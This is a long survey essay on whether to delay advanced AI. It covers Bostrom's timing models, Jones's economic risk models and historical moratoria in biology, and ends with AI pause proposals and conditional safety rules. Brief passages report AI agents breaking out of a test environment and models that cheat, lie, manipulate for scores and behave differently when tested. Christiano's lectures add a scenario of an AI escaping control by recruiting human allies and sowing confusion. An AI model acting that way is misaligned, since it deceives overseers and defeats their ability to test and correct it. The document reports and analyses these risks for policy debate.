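If the technology would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay has to lower the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300.

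Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with. A year's delay is worthwhile if it would cut the chance that a technology kills everyone from 2% to 1%, but not if the chance would stay at 20%. For someone who counts only people alive today and believes the technology would end all death, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points. That is impossible if they put the risk at 5%, so they should not want the pause. If the technology would instead prevent a tenth of deaths, the pause would need to cut the risk by only 0.75 points.

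Counting lives may also overstate the harm of waiting, because most people who die in a given year are old. If the technology would have given each of them ten more years, while extinction would take forty years from the average person, the break-even falls from 0.75 points to about 0.19. But if the technology would make old people young again, those who die during the delay lose as much as anyone.

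### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He has in mind its potential to rejuvenate people. He argues that everyone alive today will die without it, so doing nothing isn't safe either.

In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence either now or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

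Most people who want a pause don't want it to last forever, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. In that model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year while people go on dying. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Some results from the formula:

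| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. Long waits occur at intermediate research speeds and very high levels of risk.

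The formula probably overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. The real figure is under 0.8%, because people tend to die late in life. If research cut the risk by 10% a year, waiting would be worthwhile at any starting risk above about 6% with the real death rate, compared with about 19% in Bostrom's version.

He also finds that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, since most of the promised 1,400 years are far away, or if they would not stake the life they have on a much longer one. They should wait less if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer. His general result remains that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high.

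A delay is worth only what people learn or fix during it, so the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers can learn more once they have the actual system to study, and Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after they have it. He recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He would use test results to decide when to end the pause. His plan assumes the system is safe to study, but OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment.

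People have different stakes in how soon advanced AI is launched. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, but they may not agree. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *full speed ahead* he calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

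Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* consider only people alive now. When readers questioned this, he replied that he would not argue that it was the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He had planned a second analysis that would count future people, but he explains in the paper's online version that he set it aside for length and might never write it.

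### Counting future people

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed. Stars are burning fuel that could support enormous numbers of people, so every year's delay in settling space means that a great many possible lives never happen. But the stars will burn for billions of years, so such a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them.

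Suppose that humanity could last a billion years and that each year would be equally valuable. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.75 points when only present lives count. Lowering the chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

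Two people who agree about the risk of AI and the speed of safety research can still want very different policies, depending on whether they count future generations or only people alive today. Neither calculation is obviously right. If a government counted future generations and took the result literally, it could ask living people to give up nearly anything for a minute improvement in safety, which is much like Weitzman's problem with unlimited losses. But a government that counted only living people would treat the end of humanity as no worse than 8 billion separate deaths.

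### How much is growth worth?

AI might bring wealth as well as longer lives, but extra wealth is worth less to people who already have plenty. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that this diminishing value can determine whether AI's benefits justify taking a large existential risk.

In Charles Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. In the model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk, so the threshold is 10. A year of life for an average American is worth about 6 times yearly consumption today, and that ratio rises as people get richer.

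How fast the value of a year of life rises depends on γ, the constant that measures risk aversion in the common formula for u. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of benefit, however rich they are. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before it reaches 10. That takes 40 years of AI, with a total extinction risk of about a third. If γ is 2, benefits approach a ceiling as income rises, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached about 4%.

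The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At a risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. Jones compares normal growth of 2% a year with either 10% growth or a "singularity", which he models in the limiting case as immediate infinite consumption. The table shows the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting.

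| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, there is a ceiling on how much wealth can benefit people, so infinite wealth is hardly worth more risk than 10% growth. Halving the death rate justifies far more risk, because longer lives and extinction are both matters of survival and the ceiling on wealth doesn't apply. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on its medical benefits. If AI made people rich but did not help them live longer, the acceptable risk in most of these models would be only a few percent.

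Giving more weight to the future lowers the limit on acceptable risk, as in *Astronomical Waste*, if AI only makes people richer. In the singularity case with γ at 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live twice as long. This result differs from *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's society has to choose between AI now and no AI ever. If it could have the same AI a few years later, most of those generations would get their longer lives anyway.

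Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until people can make it safer. Tom Houlden extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of a pause. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version, a pause is the best choice for some values of γ and the other inputs.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. He points out that many people see extinction as worse, and that counting it that way would lower the limits.

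### Old dangers and faster growth

These models assume that life without the new technology is safe, apart from ordinary deaths. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens, so a society that stopped developing technology would keep those dangers forever, and one of them would probably destroy it eventually.

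In the earlier example, a 0.2% yearly risk adds up to about 18% over a century. If vaccines, defenses and better detection brought the risk close to zero after fifty years instead of a hundred, the total would be about 9.5%. Speeding up lowers the total even if some of those years are more dangerous than earlier ones, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage.

Growth may also make people more careful. A rich society gives up less when it spends money on safety, and has more to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report, describes this as a "pivot to safety". Existential risk may then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as pollution has done in some countries. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually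 above zero and may be high.

The case for moving quickly through the dangerous period depends on the danger coming from having a technology. Speed helps much less if the danger comes from developing one. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe carry a total risk of about 10%, whether they take one year or thirty. Running them at the same time may be worse, since nobody can use the results of one to make the next safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speeding up is ambiguous when the danger comes from development, and one of their examples is building an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown.

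Safety policy has to respond to technological growth. Two economists give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever technology does. If technology grows slowly, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows fast enough to outrun the timetable, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner give two reasons why the policy response to AI might fail. Countries and companies may not coordinate, and the AI's goals may become fixed before anyone sees how large the risk is.

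The argument is also about speeding up everything at once, so it doesn't cover speeding up AI without the defenses against it. It is a good argument against stopping all technology but a much weaker one for speeding up frontier AI.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman favor slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes industries more productive but may be harmful, and an industry that has adopted it cannot easily go back. People learn about the danger over time, so adopting slowly has option value. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose by finding out late.

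Their result holds only if the damage is at least partly irreversible, as Jones notes, and if people can safely keep using the old technology while they wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume they can't, which explains much of the difference between the two papers. For AI, the case for waiting depends on how much danger people face from other sources in the meantime, and how much of it AI would remove. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, a pause adds little risk if it lasts two years but a lot if it lasts fifty.

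### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Precaution can also cost money instead of time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much of that people should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

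Let s be the share of income that goes on safety. The best share satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones begins with cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life. They multiply to 1.8%.

His main estimate is much higher. It assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that unlimited spending could remove half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

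| Assumptions | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending much less effective | 7.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| Some weight on future people, equal in number to people today | 29.5% |

Only the last row accounts for future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. This happens when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. In the main estimate, for instance, the best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1%.

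The model's weak point is that nobody has good evidence on how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. In its main estimate, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade only lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Still, the model is useful for comparing spending with a pause. If money can buy the same research without delaying AI's benefits, it may be the cheaper precaution. If researchers mainly need time with each new system before the next one arrives, extra money won't replace a pause.

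### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Some precautions work only if somebody can stop everyone who would ignore them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explored how far such enforcement might go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and nobody knows whether the urn contains a black one.

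The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an alternative history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few people can get. If they had needed only sand and a microwave oven, a few murderous people could have destroyed one city after another. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, such devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and some people will always want to do terrible things.

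Bostrom considers two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from using a dangerous technology. In its extreme form, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would screen the recordings, and officers would step in when something looked dangerous. The other is global governance strong enough to stop any state from using or developing such a technology. He argues that if the hypothesis is true, people have a reason to want these abilities, which they would have to weigh against everything that could go wrong. He doesn't say that governments should build either of them now.

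Precautions such as mass surveillance and world government could themselves do permanent harm. A government that can watch everyone can also find every opponent, and a world government would have no neighbors to resist it or take in its refugees. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that a small group of researchers with unusual values has shaped the study of existential risk, and that its fear of extinction could justify dangerous measures such as mass surveillance. Ord uses the term "world in chains" for a global regime that controls people through surveillance and indoctrination. *AI acceleration* describes a regime that would face no threat from inside or outside, so nothing would ever end it.

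This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition, and he lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause on AI could backfire. A national ban with an exception for the military could also concentrate power by moving AI development into secret programs, and a government might then use the AI against its own people.

One reply is that the risk of disaster can be compared with the risk of tyranny. Suppose global surveillance would cut the chance of an existential disaster this century from 10% to 2%, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall to about 7%, and surveillance would be worth considering. If the chance of tyranny were 10%, the total would rise to about 12%. But these numbers are at least as uncertain as any estimate of AI risk, and the people who would hold the power have an interest in estimates that favor surveillance.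 The comparison also makes surveillance look better than it is, because the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis need not be permanent, and risking a permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which people could recover would be a bad trade.

How much surveillance a precaution requires depends on how many people could do the dangerous thing, and few technologies need controls on everyone. Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by monitoring uranium, plutonium and the facilities that process them. Training the most capable AI still takes very large data centers, and Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend big training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their largest centers are idle. An AI company ahead of its rivals could also use part of that lead to pause on its own, which would require no new government powers.

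Cremer and Kemp's objection is therefore strong against permanent, universal surveillance but much weaker against inspecting a few dozen buildings. Better algorithms and chips could eventually let people build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, though. To stop them, a government would have to watch far more people, so refusing narrow controls now could lead to demands for much broader ones later.

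## Bans and moratoria on a technology

A moratorium is a temporary stop, with or without stated conditions for lifting it, while a ban has no planned end. Most examples come from biology, where researchers have tried both. Scientists and governments have stopped several lines of research without monitoring the whole population. Few people could do the work, and most of them depended on others for money, materials or permission.

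### How a stop works

A ban or moratorium usually begins when someone who understands the work raises the alarm, since outsiders seldom know enough to do so in time. The warning then has to reach everyone who could do the dangerous work, and all of them have to heed it. If each laboratory has a 99% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with ten laboratories and about 13% with 200.

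Persuasion may not last, so a ban or moratorium also needs a control point, something developers require and someone else controls, such as grants, special materials or a license. It also needs a rule for when it ends. Without one, it may continue long after the danger has passed, or collapse when people lose patience.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from different sources, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy such combinations. In 1973, according to *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram 2023), a group of scientists wrote to the heads of the American scientific academies about possible hazards. In July 1974 Berg and others published a second letter, asking researchers to "voluntarily defer" some experiments until a conference could discuss them. As far as anyone can tell, everybody complied,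 although the research had not harmed anyone and Berg admitted that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile experiments.

The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. After three days, the scientists agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment, and to develop safer organisms to carry the new DNA. Most work could then resume, but they continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, including some with DNA from pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience and saw little sign of the hazards people had feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

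The moratorium lasted about seven months and required little sacrifice. It had a clear end, and the people who called for it wanted to get back to work. Graded rules then replaced it, and scientists could loosen them as they learned more, as should happen when a delay has option value.

Asilomar also had serious gaps. Sundaram notes that about 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and that critics have asked whether the biologists were mainly trying to avoid stricter regulation. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. In those years the Soviet Union was building Biopreparat, a secret weapons program that used genetic engineering, and a letter in a scientific journal could not have stopped it.

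### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, usually so that scientists can learn which natural changes would be dangerous. Flu researchers voluntarily paused the work in January 2012. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year.

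On October 17, 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens in federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had a policy for deciding which experiments to fund. NIH lifted it on December 19, 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals to do such experiments.

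Withholding federal grants was an effective way to restrict research at American universities, but the pause did not bind privately funded laboratories or other countries. The review that replaced it covered only a handful of projects in the following years, and critics said its definition let risky work through. The argument became much more bitter after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until they had a replacement policy.

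The first pause met its formal condition for ending when the government wrote a policy, but scientists still disagreed about how likely an accident was and how much the experiments helped to prevent pandemics. A pause that ends when officials complete a procedure can end even if no one has settled whether the work is safe.

### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the changes on. By 2015, a cheap gene-editing tool called CRISPR had made this practical enough to worry the scientists who used it. In March, Berg and other scientists publicly discouraged any attempt in people. In December, an international summit in Washington concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad social agreement. It said research could continue on embryos that nobody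 would implant.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The summit had no control point of its own. National rules varied, thousands of people knew how to use CRISPR, and a fertility clinic needed no rare materials to use it. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a more formal moratorium, under which governments would ban clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then decide for itself, but only after public notice and debate. Governments never adopted the proposal as a global rule. In May 2025, three scientific and industry groups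 in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

The norm against heritable genome editing seems to have survived He Jiankui's violation, since his punishment and disgrace made imitation less attractive. It could survive because the direct harm was limited to three children. If a single violation had been enough to cause an existential catastrophe, punishing him afterward would have been too late.

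### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth overwhelmingly uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it.

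On December 12, 2024, according to HuffPost Greece, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work towards mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had hoped to make mirror organisms one day but changed their minds after studying the danger. They thought the ability to build one was "at least a decade away" and would take large investment.

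That makes this the earliest warning of the four. No company or patient depends on mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules are useful because they can last longer in the body than ordinary drugs, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. The Collingridge dilemma is milder than usual here because scientists learned enough to worry while stopping was still easy.

In 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" mirror life is a very bad idea. Preventing it is proving harder than one might think, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Scientists have to decide how close they may come to making a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, for example, would assemble mirror proteins cheaply for medicine but would also be a big step towards a living cell. The Straits Times favors global rules,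 limits on work aimed at mirror life, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, while keeping useful mirror molecules legal.

In 2026 there were mostly warnings and proposals. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of possible catastrophe, that RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and that specialists met in Singapore in September. It also reports doubts among British government advisers, who said the reversed structure might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. As with the first atomic test, nobody can safely find out by experiment whether the danger is real.

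### How often has restraint held?

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked promising. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and a bomb that Edward Teller planned but nobody built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas later said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed further study.

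A list of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds, but for nuclear weapons programs we can estimate the rate. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programs that states started or considered, and says most were abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so roughly 70 to 75% of these programs ended without a lasting arsenal. That is a much better record than many people expected during the Cold War, but it would be a poor one for a technology that could destroy the world the first time anyone built it.

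Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt machines leave few records, while new weapons and broken treaties are memorable. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But his list probably overcounts restraint too, because some of the cases may have other explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought gasoline cars more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. Maas says that cost, doubts about feasibility and political infighting explain many cases, and that treaties, public pressure or concern about risk seems to have been decisive in only a few. So his list is better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than that fear of catastrophe can stop them.

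He also says that a single country or institution gave up a technology more easily when development took a long time and earned nothing along the way, when one institution was in charge, or when the public disliked the idea. In 2022 he thought these features were weak or absent in AI. The first two still are, since AI companies earn money from every model and several of them compete. But public opinion has changed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites figures from late 2026 in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly.

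### Attempts to stop frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter said developers should use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments should impose a moratorium if companies would not pause.

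No leading company announced a pause in response to the letter, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed it, launched his own AI company that July. Governments organized safety summits and collected voluntary promises, and within about a year Google and Anthropic had models that rivaled GPT-4. The proposed pause had alarm behind it and only a small number of developers to restrain, but there was no control point for enforcing it. Its end condition was also weak, because six months could pass without anyone having written the rules.

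The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, replaced the fixed period with conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and more than 100,000 people eventually signed it. The genome-editing summit set almost the same two conditions in 2015. These conditions are better than a date because they describe what has to change, but the appeal didn't specify who would decide that they had been met.

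Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to supply the missing authority. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban.

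The bill, introduced in September 2026, has little chance of becoming law soon. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the November elections. Even if every Democrat voted for a ban, overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Some supporters of regulation also have doubts. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

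| Case | Who could do the work | Control point | Cost of stopping | End condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few laboratories | Peer pressure, then NIH grants | Months of delay | Conference, then safety rules | Held, then relaxed |
| Gain-of-function | Few specialized laboratories | US federal grants | Some pandemic research | New review policy | Lifted, then reimposed |
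| Heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | National laws | Low so far | Safety and social agreement | Broken in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Grants, possibly DNA orders | Low | Convincing evidence of safety | Not yet tested |
| AI, 2023 letter | Few companies | None | High | Six months | Ignored |
| AI, 2026 bill | Few companies | Federal approval | High | Safety rules for the pause, none for the ban | Not law |

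Slowing AI, like pausing recombinant DNA research, would require only a few people to agree. In an interview written up by Reed, Geoffrey Irving said that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they all agreed. But AI companies would have to give up the product they exist to sell, whereas Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments.

### Can anyone define what to stop?

A ban on superintelligence forbids a level of ability that no regulator can measure in advance. A company might discover only after training a model that it had reached that level. The Sanders and Casar bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions.

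Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. In a published version, he reportedly argues that today's training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. If so, a literal ban on models that can deceive could cover products already on sale, and officials would have to decide how much deception to allow.

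A model's inputs are easier to limit than its outputs. Christiano describes slowing down as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". Existing systems would stay available, and Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks they could still transform science and medicine even if no successors were built. But a limit on size would not cover improvements in method. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he wants companies to pause these too until they can protect their models and research secrets. Outsiders would find that pause harder to check, because companies can improve an algorithm without putting up a new building.

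### Would the work move elsewhere?

Politicians most often object that if one country stops, another will carry on. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he called a stop "infeasible and undesirable" (Common Dreams), though he wants laws to slow AI down. *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that a pause would never attract enough countries and would be either leaky or abandoned.

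One reply is that inventing something is much harder than copying it. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that innovation needs capital, skilled people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, a combination few countries have, so it is easier to prevent a new technology than to stop an existing one from spreading. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, for instance by learning from American models' outputs. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China, the main rival, somewhat, and limits on computing power would probably shrink the American lead without eliminating it.

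These estimates are encouraging for a slowdown of months, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research immediately to show it is serious, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks fail, as slowly as it safely can.

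People who want a global pause also disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that stopping could make things worse if the company's rivals keep going, because less careful people would then build the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Alexander's objection is stronger for a company with close rivals than for a country with a lead, since a country can stop all its own companies at once.

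### Would progress resume with a jump?

Suppose the largest AI training run would normally grow fourfold each year, and a two-year moratorium stops training while companies keep buying chips. When the moratorium ends, the first new run can be 16 times as large as the last one. Developers return immediately to the old trend without having built the models in between, which might have revealed problems while they were still manageable.

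The rule for ending the moratorium can prevent this. If the law allowed training runs to grow only fourfold a year from the old level, development would stay two years behind the old trend, and researchers could study each step. Someone would have to enforce that limit while expensive chips sat idle, so it would be better to slow chip purchases too.

Others fear instead that a pause would become permanent. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI now depends on a huge flow of investment, that a pause would frighten investors away, and that people might then never build superintelligence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this implausible because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. The history of recombinant DNA supports her, since an industry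 grew up soon after the moratorium, but nuclear power shows that some technologies recover slowly. A single pause is unlikely to cause both a jump and a permanent stop, because a jump requires investors to keep paying for chips and a permanent stop requires them to leave.

### Christiano's case for slowing early

If a government waits until AI is plainly dangerous before trying to shut it down, the attempt could fail, and Christiano devoted much of his lectures to the reasons. A system trying to escape control could recruit human allies and set people with different goals against each other. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his example of a government taking drastic action while the public can't tell whether the AI is to blame, or whether officials or companies are abusing it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI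 Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports from the lectures that people may refuse to give up a system their competitors still use.

Warning may also come late. Models can already recognize some tests and adjust their behavior, and Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. By then, stopping might be more dangerous than it is now. If a company builds a very powerful model and holds it back, a foreign government may steal it. The company would then find it much harder to stop, because a rival would have the same model.

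He concludes that developers should slow down now, until they have the security, oversight and agreements they would need to slow down later. This is an option-value argument for preserving the ability to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, also thinks the case for "building the brakes" is strong, and that the hard questions are about how to do it in practice.

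Slowing AI progress early can be useful because it gives companies time to secure their computers and governments time to train inspectors before a more dangerous model arrives. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that adjustable limits would be better than a full pause, because nobody knows when the critical period will come and a pause could use up its time while there is little useful to do. This objection is reasonable, and it would be serious if the only purpose of slowing were to study models that don't exist yet.

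Christiano bases his urgency on forecasts he admits are subjective. He told Patel that superintelligence has about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of AI taking over in that time is closer to 10% than 1%. If progress turns out to be slower, an immediate slowdown would give up benefits to make preparations that could have been made later. Better security would still be worth having, because it guards against what he calls one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome, in which an adversary already has the technology by the time the United States decides that AI is too dangerous to continue.

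## Permission tied to tests, thresholds and waiting periods

A conditional rule lets work continue until a system crosses a defined threshold, then requires a set response, such as a stronger safeguard or a stop. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a rule. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it because they expect it to require little more than tests until then, while someone who expects dangerous AI next year can accept it because they expect its restrictions to apply by then. AI companies have written such rules for themselves since 2023, and lawmakers are now trying to make some of them binding.

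### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Suppose a company worries that its next model could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. It first has to define this ability in a way it can test, for example as a specified rise in novices' success at difficult laboratory tasks. It then runs the test, perhaps by giving one group of novices the model and another group only the internet.

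If the group with the model does much better, the rule requires safeguards, which might include filters that refuse such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it elsewhere). Somebody then decides whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. An outsider should check the tests and the decision, because the company makes money only if it goes ahead.

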